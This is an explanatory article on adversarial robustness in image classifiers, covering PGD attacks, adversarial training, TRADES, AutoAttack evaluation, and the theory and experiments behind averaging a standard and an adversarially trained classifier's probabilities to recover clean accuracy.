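# Mixing Standard and Adversarially Trained Classifiers to Recover Clean Accuracy

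## What does adversarial training cost, and why combine two models?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Ordinary training makes these networks accurate on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can change a network's answer by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training data, removes part of this weakness, but the resulting network makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Several methods try to recover the lost accuracy by combining an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one.

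### Classifiers and adversarial examples

For each picture a classifier computes one number per class, the logit, and its answer is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that for logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ the probability of class *i* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change these probabilities. Doubling every logit keeps the same top class but raises its probability from 0.84 to 0.98. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions with very different confidence, which matters when averaging their probabilities.

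An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible perturbation could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a quick way to compute such perturbations, the fast gradient sign method. It uses the loss, the quantity that training tries to lower. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The attacker changes every value by the same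 small amount in the direction that increases it. One network in that paper misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

A change to an image usually counts as "small" if no pixel value moves by more than a fixed limit, ε. In an ordinary 8-bit image, each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The common limit for the CIFAR datasets (small pictures in 10 or 100 classes) is ε = 8/255 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. A value of 120 may therefore end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and all the values in the picture may move by up to this limit at once. For ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual limit is 4/255. Mathematicians call the largest change to any one coordinate the ℓ∞ norm, so attacks under this kind of limit are called ℓ∞ attacks. Attackers must also keep every value within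 the range that an image can hold, which they do by clipping, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

The limit and the attacker's knowledge make up the threat model. Under the standard white-box assumption, the attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute any gradient.

### Projected gradient descent

A single gradient step is a crude attack, because the gradient changes as the picture moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step:

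1. Start from the original picture plus a random perturbation within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and move every pixel value a fixed distance up or down, whichever raises the loss.
3. Pull back to the limit any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, then go to step 2 again.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. They worried that the search might stop at a low local peak of the loss and miss a far more damaging perturbation elsewhere within the limit. So they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients would not do much better than PGD. Later tests showed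 that this was too optimistic for PGD with a fixed step size, but the attack was good enough to train against.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

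Here *x* is a picture, *y* its correct class, δ the perturbation and *L* the loss. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses the network's weights to minimize that maximum (the outer minimum). In practice, the trainer runs PGD on a batch of pictures against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of two levels each, so every update needs seven extra gradient computations. Adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

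Adversarial training also requires a network with more capacity. An ordinary classifier needs a boundary that separates the training pictures, while a robust one must keep a whole box of side 2ε around each picture on the correct side. That boundary is more complicated, and a network too small to represent it may fail completely. Some of the small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD gave the same class for every input. Their large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered pictures with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on unaltered pictures and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

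TRADES, the best-known variant, makes the exchange between the two goals explicit. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the observation that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. Either it already gets the unaltered picture wrong, or it gets the picture right but the boundary lies within ε of it. The TRADES loss has one term for each:

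$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L(f(x),\, y) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x),\, f(x'))\Big]$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The right-hand term compares the network's output on the picture with its output on a perturbed copy *x′*, and the correct label does not enter into it. It penalises any change of output, which pushes the boundary away from the data. The factor 1/λ sets how much the penalty counts. Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 at ten settings of it, of which four show the pattern:

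| 1/λ | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness gets steadily worse. Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robustness by about 18, whereas going from 3 to 5 lowers accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robustness by one. Each row is a separate network, so anyone who wants a different balance has to train again from the start.

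### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the perturbation limit. Ideally it would cover every permitted perturbation, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing this exactly is intractable in general and NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate of the true figure, and a weak attack makes it too high. Certification methods give a guaranteed lower bound, but it is often far below the true figure.

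Flattering figures were common. PGD needs a step size, and a bad choice can spoil it. Cross-entropy has a subtler problem. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has nothing to follow. Scaling up the logits is enough to produce this, although it changes none of the network's answers. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing left for the user to tune:

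- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss is PGD that manages its own step size. It starts with large steps, checks its progress at set points, and when progress stalls it halves the step and resumes from the best perturbation so far.
- Auto-PGD on the "difference of logits ratio" tries to raise the logit of a chosen wrong class above that of the correct one. It divides the gap between them by the spread among the top logits, so rescaling the logits cannot hide the gradient. It tries nine wrong classes for each image.
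- FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes, turns the problem round and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It makes random changes and watches the network's output scores, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as broken if any one of AutoAttack's four attacks succeeds, and the variety matters. In Croce and Hein's tests, one defended CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD on cross-entropy but 0% against the logit-ratio version. On another, FAB broke no images, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Of 49 published models, all but one had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their original papers had reported, and 13 were more than ten points lower. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network ended at 44.04%, only three points below its reported accuracy. Results like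 that are why adversarial training remained the main defence while many rivals fell out of use. AutoAttack became the standard test, including for the public RobustBench leaderboard.

### Keeping both models

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares a strong standard model with a leading robust one on CIFAR-100. The standard model, a ResNet-152, has a clean accuracy of 91.38% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% under AutoAttack. The robust model, a WideResNet-70-16, scores 75.22% and 42.67%, so it misclassifies 1,616 more of the 10,000 unattacked test images. Adversarial training does not account for the whole gap, since the two networks differ in design and the standard one used extra training data. Users still face much the same choice in practice, because standard models gain a great deal from such data and the benefit for robust ones is less clear. The gap for comparable pairs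 is smaller on CIFAR-10, at about 5 points, and on ImageNet, at about 7, but *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 robust models and found an average deficit in clean accuracy on every benchmark.

Most attempts to narrow the gap have focused on better training. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) instead combines a trained standard classifier, *g*, with a trained robust classifier, *h*, without retraining either. This means *g* can come from whatever large-scale training currently gives the best clean accuracy, *h* can come from the best available robust method, and a newer model can replace either one later. Users can also change the balance between clean and robust accuracy at inference, whereas with TRADES they would have to train a new network.

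Combining the two models takes more computation, because both networks may have to run on every image. For the CIFAR-100 pair, that means about 39% more arithmetic than running the robust model alone. The combination can also lose robustness. Under attack, *g* misclassifies practically every image, so relying on it for attacked images loses the robustness that *h* gained from adversarial training, which lowered its clean accuracy.

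The two models can be combined in three ways. The simplest is to run both networks and average their output probabilities, either in a fixed proportion or in one that a small additional network, called a gate, sets for each image. Another is to have a router send each image to *g* or *h* and use only that network's answer. The third is to average the networks' weights, which produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. Weight averaging is the most restrictive, since it generally requires both networks to share an architecture and a starting point, as Bai and colleagues note in the MixedNUTS paper. It could not combine the ResNet and the WideResNet above.

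## How does averaging the two models' probabilities work, and what does it guarantee?

The formula for averaging the two networks' probabilities in a fixed proportion grew out of locally biased smoothing, an older method for two-class problems.

### Locally biased smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes an existing classifier harder to attack. It adds different random noise to many copies of the image, runs the classifier on each copy and averages the outputs. The noise usually follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation σ that the user chooses. Averaging smooths out small irregularities in the decision boundary, where researchers suspect adversarial examples lie.

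*Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2022) showed that smoothing with noise centred on zero cannot help linear classifiers. Take a two-class classifier that answers +1 if its score $g(x)$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the score is linear in the pixel values, the noise cancels out in the average, so the smoothed classifier gives exactly the same answers as the original. Smoothing does change neural networks, because they are not linear, but too much of it is harmful. As the noise level σ grows, the smoothed classifier approaches one that gives the same answer for every image, which is robust to any attack but useless.

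Anderson and Sojoudi therefore let the noise have a mean other than zero, and let that mean depend on the image. Suppose that the mean may shift each pixel value by at most γ, and that the true class $y(x)$, either +1 or −1, is known. The best choice shifts every pixel value by γ in whichever direction favours the true class. To a first approximation, the score becomes

$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) + \gamma\, y(x)\, \|\nabla g(x)\|_*$$

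where $\|\nabla g(x)\|_*$ is, for this kind of limit, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The shift is the fast gradient sign method in reverse, since it lowers the loss.

The true class is unknown in practice, so the method uses a second classifier's prediction to decide which way to push the score. Anderson and Sojoudi call this classifier a direction oracle. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which returns the class of the stored training image closest to *x*. If the score is 0.3, the gradient term is 2 and γ is 0.25, the push is 0.5. A neighbour of class +1 raises the score to 0.8, while a neighbour of class −1 lowers it to −0.2 and changes the predicted class. As γ grows, the push dominates and the method turns into the nearest-neighbour classifier.

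Anderson and Sojoudi tested the method on handwritten digits, separating eights from all other digits with only ten stored images for the nearest-neighbour step. With heavy noise, the accuracy of ordinary smoothing fell to chance level, 50%. The biased version levelled off at the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which remained accurate under PGD attacks. However, the attacks targeted only the original network, which they acknowledge may partly explain the result.

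They also described both kinds of smoothing as a gradual shift from a base classifier, usually tuned for clean accuracy, towards a limiting classifier, which they argued should be optimized for robust accuracy. An adversarially trained network fits that description much better than ten stored digits do.

### From two classes to many

Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, extended the method to any number of classes. Their starting point applied the two-class formula to each class separately. With $g_i(x)$ and $h_i(x)$ as the outputs of the standard classifier and the oracle for class *i*, the score for that class is

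$$g_i(x) + \gamma\, h_i(x)\, \|\nabla g_i(x)\|_*$$

This version is flawed because a class can win just by having a steep gradient. If γ = 1 and the two models give "cat" outputs of 0.8 and 0.9, with a gradient term of 1, "cat" scores 1.7. If both models give "dog" only 0.1 but its gradient term is 20, "dog" scores 2.1 and wins. Bai and colleagues corrected this by dividing each score by $1 + \gamma\|\nabla g_i(x)\|_*$, which turns it into a weighted average of the two outputs. "Cat" then scores 0.85 and "dog" 0.1.

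They also replaced the oracle with a robust network, because nearest-neighbour classifiers get only about 35% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images right, whereas an adversarially trained ResNet gets about 50% right even under attack. Anderson and Sojoudi's proof of robustness for their method depended on distances to the stored images. The new method doesn't use those images, so it needed a new proof.

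The remaining gradient term now indicated how much to trust g. If g's output changes steeply around an image, g is probably easy to fool there, so h should count for more. Bai and colleagues compared four versions of this term on a pair of ResNet-18 networks under a ten-step PGD attack. The first used the gradient of each class, the second used only the gradient of g's top class, the third divided g's gradient by h's, and the fourth used the constant 1. The constant gave the best balance of clean and attacked accuracy, including in tests with other architectures, with a TRADES-trained h, and with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

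Bai and colleagues offer a likely explanation in the adaptive-smoothing paper. A gradient gives the slope at one point, but robustness depends on the whole region within the perturbation limit. An attacker may find a perturbed image at which g is wrong and its gradient is small, and the gradient-based versions would give g more weight exactly there. Using the constant also requires less computation, because the classifier does not have to compute gradients to make a prediction.

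With the constant in place, every class and every image has the same weights, $1/(1+\gamma)$ for g and $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ for h. Calling the second of these α, the mixing weight, gives the mixed classifier:

$$m_i(x) = \log\Big((1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{softmax}(g(x))_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{softmax}(h(x))_i\Big)$$

At α = 0 it gives the same answers as g, and at α = 1 the same answers as h.

### Probabilities or logits

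Bai and colleagues also tried averaging the two networks' logits in the same experiments, but averaging probabilities gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

Because a probability cannot exceed 1, g can add at most 1−α to the averaged probability of any class. A logit, however, has no upper limit. Suppose that α is 0.6 and an attacked image shows a cat. The robust classifier's logit for "cat" is 5 higher than its logit for "dog", which with two classes means a probability of 0.993 for "cat". The attack has pushed g's logit for "dog" 30 above its logit for "cat". Averaging the logits puts "dog" ahead, because 0.4 × 30 = 12 is more than 0.6 × 5 = 3. Averaging the probabilities gives the correct answer, with about 0.596 for "cat" and 0.404 for "dog". Pushing g's logits further would hardly change these averages, because g's probability for "dog" is already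 almost 1. If the logits are averaged instead, a larger α only increases the gap the attacker needs in g's logits, to more than 45 at α = 0.9.

The logarithm in the formula doesn't change the predicted class, since the class with the largest probability also has the largest logarithm. It is there for testing. Most attack programs are written for classifiers that output logits, and they apply the softmax themselves. If they are given probabilities, they apply a second softmax, which compresses the differences between classes. With ten classes, a probability of 100% would become 23%. Bai and colleagues warn that this extra softmax can cause gradient masking, in which an attack fails because its gradients are uninformative, even though adversarial examples exist. The logarithm prevents the distortion because applying the softmax to log probabilities returns the original probabilities. Attack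 programs can then be used on the mixed classifier as on an ordinary network.

### The margin lemma

An attacker who knows about g and h can try to exploit both at once. The damage that a completely compromised g can do depends on h's confidence margin, which is the probability of h's top class minus that of its second class.

Let $p_i$ be g's probability for class *i* and $q_i$ be h's, and let *y* be the class that h gives to the unperturbed image *x*. Bai and colleagues call h certifiably robust at *x* with margin μ and radius *r* if, for every perturbation δ of size at most *r* and every other class *i*,

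$$q_y(x+\delta) \ge q_i(x+\delta) + \mu$$

Certification results usually show only that the top class stays the same, which corresponds to a margin of zero, but here the top class must also stay ahead by at least μ.

The lemma states that if α is at least 1/2 and h is certifiably robust at *x* with radius *r* and margin

$$\tau = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

then the mixed classifier also answers *y* for every perturbation of size at most *r*. The proof takes any such perturbation and any other class *i*, and subtracts the mixed probability of *i* from that of *y*. With every probability evaluated at $x+\delta$, the difference is

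$$D = (1-\alpha)(p_y - p_i) + \alpha(q_y - q_i)$$

The probabilities from g lie between 0 and 1, so the worst that g can do is to give *y* nothing and *i* everything. This makes $p_y - p_i$ at least −1, and therefore

$$D \ge -(1-\alpha) + \alpha(q_y - q_i)$$

By assumption $q_y - q_i$ is at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. Multiplying that by α gives 1−α, so

$$D \ge -(1-\alpha) + (1-\alpha) = 0$$

Therefore, no other class can overtake *y*. A tie would require g to give some class a probability of exactly 1, which a softmax of finite logits never does.

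The proof covers every perturbation within the radius, including any that an attacker designs with full knowledge of both networks and α. It makes no assumption about g, so g could have no robustness.

α must be at least 1/2 because no margin can exceed 1. At α = 0.5 the threshold τ is exactly 1, so h would have to be completely certain. The threshold falls to 0.667 at α = 0.6, 0.333 at α = 0.75 and 0.111 at α = 0.9. At α = 0.4 it would be 1.5, which no margin can reach, so g could determine the mixture's answer on any image if it were confident enough. In MixedNUTS, Bai and colleagues restrict α to between 1/2 and 1 from the outset.

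The threshold is also tight, meaning that no smaller one would work without further assumptions about g. If a permitted perturbation brings h's margin below τ, and g gives h's second class a probability of 1, or close enough to it, on the same perturbed image, the second class wins. A particular g may not do this, since an attack that lowers h's margin does not necessarily push g toward the same class, but the lemma assumes nothing about g that would rule it out. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) applies the same worst-case reasoning to voting ensembles. It certifies the ensemble's answer only if that answer would still win after every member without a certificate moved all its votes to the runner-up.

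The lemma holds whether or not h's answer is right. If h misclassifies an unaltered image with a margin above τ, the mixed classifier makes the same mistake, even if g is perfect.

### Three images at α = 0.6

The table applies the threshold to three invented pictures of a cat. With α = 0.6, h's margin must be 0.667 to ensure that no output of g can overturn h's prediction. Each cell gives the probabilities of "cat", "dog" and "truck", in that order.

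| Picture | Standard classifier g | Robust classifier h | Margin of h | Mixed classifier | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.35, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.602, 0.364, 0.034 | Cat |
| Attacked, h confident | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.528, 0.448, 0.024 | Cat |
| Attacked, h less confident | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.420, 0.520, 0.060 | Dog |

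On the unaltered picture, h wrongly puts "dog" ahead of "cat", but by only 0.25. The standard classifier g gives "cat" a probability close to 1, which is enough to reverse the result despite g's smaller weight. On the first attacked picture, g gives all its probability to a wrong class, but h's margin of 0.80 is above the threshold, so the mixed classifier still chooses "cat". On the last picture, h alone would have been right, but its margin of 0.50 is below the threshold, so the attack succeeds against the mixed classifier.

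Changing α changes which pictures are classified correctly. The last picture needs an α above 0.667, since no g can overturn a margin *m* once α reaches $1/(1+m)$. But at α = 0.8 the first picture is misclassified, because "dog" beats "cat" by 0.482 to 0.476. Any α between about 0.67 and 0.79 classifies all three pictures correctly. No single α suits every image in a real test set, so the result depends on how often h is confident under attack and unsure when it is wrong. Adversarially trained networks often behave this way.

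### Certified radii

The lemma gives a guarantee for a real image only if we know that h's margin stays above τ at every point within the perturbation limit. This can be proved using a bound on how fast h's output can change, but not by testing perturbations one at a time.

Such a bound is called a Lipschitz constant. If a function has Lipschitz constant *L*, moving the input by a distance *d* changes the output by at most *L* × *d*. Let $L_y$ and $L_i$ be the constants for h's probabilities of classes *y* and *i*. A perturbation of size *d* can lower the first probability by at most $L_y d$ and raise the second by at most $L_i d$, so the gap shrinks by at most $(L_y + L_i)d$. The guarantee lasts until the gap reaches τ, which gives the certified radius

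$$r(x) = \min_{i \ne y} \frac{q_y(x) - q_i(x) - \tau}{L_y + L_i}$$

Bai and colleagues write the same formula with its numerator and denominator multiplied by α. The formula holds for any way of measuring the perturbation, as long as the Lipschitz constants use the same measure.

When h's top two class probabilities differ by 0.9 on an image, the full 0.9 gap is available to withstand a perturbation at α = 1. At α = 0.75, the threshold reduces that gap by 0.333 to 0.567, so the mixed classifier's certified radius is 63% of h's. If the gap is only 0.3, h still has a positive certified radius, but the mixed classifier at α = 0.75 has none.

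*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapts this result to mixture-of-experts models, which contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sets each expert's weight for a given image. The paper averages a standard mixture-of-experts model with a robust one, again with α at least 1/2. The guaranteed radius has the same numerator, but its denominator adds up the sensitivities of the robust model's router and all its experts, so a single highly sensitive expert can shrink the guarantee.

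Zhang and colleagues concluded that the best way to strengthen the combination was to widen the robust model's margin, so they trained the two models jointly with that aim. At α = 0.7 on CIFAR-10, joint training raised clean accuracy from 89.81% to 92.29% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 33.64% to 54.55%. The AutoAttack figures may be too high, because the attack seems to work poorly on their architecture. Their standard model, which had never seen an attacked image in training, kept 14.25% accuracy under AutoAttack, where standard classifiers normally score about zero. Joint training also removes the convenience of combining two already trained models.

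When h is itself a randomized-smoothing model, a sharper formula is available. For noise with standard deviation σ, the usual certified radius of such a model, measured as the Euclidean length of the perturbation, is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q_y) - \Phi^{-1}(q_{y'})\Big)$$

where *y′* is the second class and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is about 1.645. Bai and colleagues proved that the mixed classifier has the radius

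$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha q_y) - \Phi^{-1}(\alpha q_{y'} + 1 - \alpha)\Big)$$

This is the usual formula with different probabilities substituted. The first term, $\alpha q_y$, is the mixed probability of *y* if g assigns that class probability 0, and the second is the mixed probability of *y′* if g assigns it probability 1.

A smoothed model also has a known Lipschitz constant, about 0.8/σ, so both formulas apply to it. Take σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, which again gives a gap of 0.9:

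| Formula | Radius of h alone (α = 1) | Radius of the mixed classifier (α = 0.75) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | 0.282 | 0.178 | 63% |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.822 | 0.280 | 34% |

The sharper formula gives both classifiers larger radii, but the mixed classifier keeps a smaller share of h's radius. Most of h's radius comes from probabilities very near 0 and 1, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is steep, and averaging in a worst-case g pulls the probabilities away from those extremes. Even if h were completely certain, the mixed classifier's radius could not exceed $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, which is 0.337 in this example.

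Experiments on CIFAR-10 follow the same pattern. Bai and colleagues paired a ConvNeXt-T (97.25% clean accuracy) with smoothed models as h. They compared the mixed classifier with a smoothed model that used less noise, which is more accurate on clean images but has smaller radii, and chose α so that the mixed classifier matched its clean accuracy. For each radius, they measured the share of test images that each classifier got right with a certificate at least that large. With the Lipschitz formula, the mixed classifier certified more images at large radii and the plain smoothed model certified more at small ones. With the sharper formula, the plain smoothed model did better.

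In the adaptive-smoothing paper, Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger g, a ResNet-152 with 98.50% clean accuracy. They also replaced g's probabilities with 1 for its top class and 0 for the rest. This doesn't reduce the certified radius, since the proof already allows for the worst possible g, and it helps clean accuracy by giving the more accurate model more influence. By tuning α and σ together, they extended the certified radii well beyond those of a single smoothed model with the same clean accuracy. But that gain depends on using the Lipschitz formula. Anyone deploying a smoothed model would use the sharper formula, so the result matters mainly for robust models whose best available certificate is a Lipschitz constant. Bai and colleagues conclude that smoothed models may not suit mixing well, because under large perturbations they are often correct with low confidence.

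For a given h, mixing never enlarges the certified radius, because the formula subtracts τ from h's margin. If the mixed classifier's answer differs from h's, then h's margin on that image must be below τ, and the formula gives no positive radius. Images that h misclassifies but the mixed classifier gets right therefore have no certificate, so certified accuracy drops abruptly as soon as the radius exceeds zero.

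### Robust models without a certificate

All of these radii require h itself to be certified, through a proven Lipschitz constant or randomized smoothing. Most robust classifiers on the public leaderboards have neither. They are trained with adversarial training or TRADES, and the evidence for their robustness is that strong attacks fail to break them. The lemma is still true for such a model, but nobody has proved that its condition holds.

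One way to check the condition approximately is to run a strong attack that minimizes h's margin and see whether the smallest margin found is above τ. As with robust accuracy, this estimate tends to be too optimistic.

Bai and colleagues also estimated a local Lipschitz constant, which limits how much h's output changes near a particular image. A local constant is enough for the proof if it holds throughout the perturbation limit. For a TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, they used PGD to search for the largest change in each class's probability within 8/255. The largest change they found averaged about 0.125 over classes and test images. If the top two classes each moved by that amount in the unfavourable direction, a gap of 0.9 would shrink to 0.65, which is enough for the guarantee to hold at any α above about 0.61.

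That calculation is encouraging but weaker than it looks. PGD finds large changes without proving that larger ones are impossible. The average also includes classes whose probability stays close to zero whatever the attacker does, so the probabilities of the two classes that decide the answer may well change by more than 0.125. Averaging over images can also hide larger changes on the vulnerable ones, which an attacker would choose.

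## Why does averaging gain more accuracy than it loses in robustness?

Replacing the robust classifier h with the standard classifier g loses far more robustness than it gains in accuracy. For the two CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks that Bai and colleagues studied most closely, it would raise clean accuracy from 83.53% to 95.28% but cut accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 44.17% to 0.10%. Averaging the two classifiers gives a better tradeoff. In three pairs of networks, Bai and colleagues found that a mixed classifier could make half as many clean errors as h while keeping 80% of h's accuracy under attack. For the ResNet-18 pair, that would mean gaining about 8 of a possible 12 points of clean accuracy and losing about 9 of 44 points of accuracy under attack.

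The accuracy gained and the robustness lost are roughly equal in percentage points, but the mixture recovers about 70% of the missing accuracy while losing 20% of the robustness. This is possible because h tends to have high confidence when it withstands an attack and low confidence when it misclassifies an unaltered image.

### Confidence when right and when wrong

Bai and colleagues measured the confidence margins of both ResNet-18 networks, separately for right and wrong answers:

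| Network and images | Accuracy | Mean margin when right | Mean margin when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, unaltered | 95.28% | 0.982 | 0.698 |
| Standard, under PGD | 0.10% | 0.602 | 0.998 |
| Standard, under AutoAttack | 0.00% | – | 0.986 |
| Robust, unaltered | 83.53% | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| Robust, under PGD | 44.17% | 0.768 | 0.635 |
| Robust, under AutoAttack | 40.75% | 0.774 | 0.553 |

AutoAttack normally discards perturbations that fail to change the prediction, so they altered its code to return the perturbation with the smallest margin. For this purpose they ran only the two Auto-PGD attacks, because FAB and Square Attack did not cause errors on any additional images.

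The robust network's mean margin is 0.774 on images it classifies correctly under AutoAttack and 0.434 on unaltered images it misclassifies. The medians are further apart, at 0.933 and 0.378, because a minority of small margins lowers the first mean and a minority of confident mistakes raises the second.

The standard network g shows the opposite pattern, with a mean margin of 0.998 on its wrong answers under PGD and 0.982 on its right answers on unaltered images. PGD keeps raising the loss after the answer has changed, and ordinary training doesn't limit how far the loss can rise. On unaltered images, however, g's confidence is useful because it outweighs h's prediction when h has low confidence.

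### A range for the mixing weight

By the margin lemma, no output of g can overturn an answer that h gives with margin *m* once α reaches $1/(1+m)$. The typical attacked image that h gets right, with a margin of 0.933, is therefore safe when

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{1+0.933} \approx 0.52$$

The same formula limits how many of h's mistakes g can correct. For the typical error on an unaltered image, with a margin of 0.378, a correction is possible only if

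$$\alpha < \frac{1}{1+0.378} \approx 0.73$$

With a mixing weight between about 0.52 and 0.73, the mixture can stay correct on a typical attacked input that the adversarially trained classifier gets right and also correct that classifier's mistake on a typical clean input. Using means instead of medians to define "typical" would narrow the range to between 0.56 and 0.70.

The upper limit is slightly too high. It assumes that g gives the correct class a probability of 1, but a lead of 0.982 lowers the limit to 0.722. It also assumes that the correct class is h's second choice. If it is only the third, g has a larger gap to close, so α must be smaller.

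Each median also covers only half of the images it describes. At α = 0.73, about half of h's clean errors cannot be corrected, however good g is. Since h misclassifies 16.47% of the test set, at least 8.2% would stay wrong, and the mixture's clean accuracy could not exceed 91.8%. At α = 0.52, the lemma's guarantee covers only about half of the attacked images that h classifies correctly. Every α in the range therefore leaves some clean errors uncorrectable and some of these attacked images without the guarantee.

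### What happens as α increases

Bai and colleagues then measured the mixture's accuracy across values of α, using a 20-step PGD attack that follows the gradient of the whole mixture. Around α = 0.5, accuracy under attack rises steeply from near zero to more than 30%, about two-thirds of the accuracy of h alone under attack. Above 0.5, clean accuracy falls much more slowly towards that of h.

The margins explain why the jump happens there. When α is below 0.5, the mixture outputs g's prediction whenever g is confident enough, and under attack g is almost always confident and wrong. When α is just above 0.5, the mixture outputs h's prediction wherever h's margin is close to 1. Half of the attacked inputs that h classifies correctly have margins of at least 0.933, so a small increase in α makes the mixture correct on many of them at once. Few of h's errors on clean inputs have margins that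 large, so the same increase does little harm to clean accuracy.

The measured robustness is higher than the lemma alone suggests. If half of the images that h classifies correctly under attack were protected, the mixture would classify about 22% of the test images correctly at α = 0.52, but the measured figure passes 30% at around α = 0.5. To defeat the mixture, a single perturbation must both reduce h's margin and make g favour the same wrong class, and PGD often fails to find one. A stronger attack might succeed more often, so part of the extra robustness may not be real.

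Bai and colleagues also attacked each network separately and passed the resulting images to the mixture. As α rose, attacks on g did less damage and attacks on h did more, which means that perturbations aimed at h were relatively harmless to g. Above α = 0.55, attacking the mixture directly did more damage than attacking either network alone.

The best α depends on the pair of networks. In later experiments with larger models, Bai and colleagues kept α between 0.815 and 1, after scaling h's logits down and g's up. Shrinking h's logits reduces its margins, so h needs more weight to override g's prediction.

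### Comparison with TRADES, IAAT and PLS

An alternative to mixing is to train one network for the desired balance between clean accuracy and robustness, which TRADES allows through its penalty factor, 1/λ. Bai and colleagues compared four WideResNet-34-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with factors of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 6. A factor of 0 is ordinary training, and 6 is the value that TRADES's developers found most robust. The mixed classifiers used the network trained at 0 as g and the one trained at 6 as h, so neither approach benefited from a better architecture.

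The two trade-off curves must meet at the ends, where the mixture gives the same answers as one of its networks. Between the ends, the mixture had much higher accuracy under 20-step PGD for the same clean accuracy.

The mixture roughly matched two newer training methods. Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training (IAAT) gives each training image its own perturbation limit. Properly Learned Smoothening (PLS) averages a network's weights during training and smooths its logits by training it on the outputs of other networks. Bai and colleagues trained an IAAT network with the same architecture and took the PLS figures from the original PLS paper. The mixture's curve passes through IAAT's result of 89.19% clean accuracy and 53.73% accuracy under PGD.

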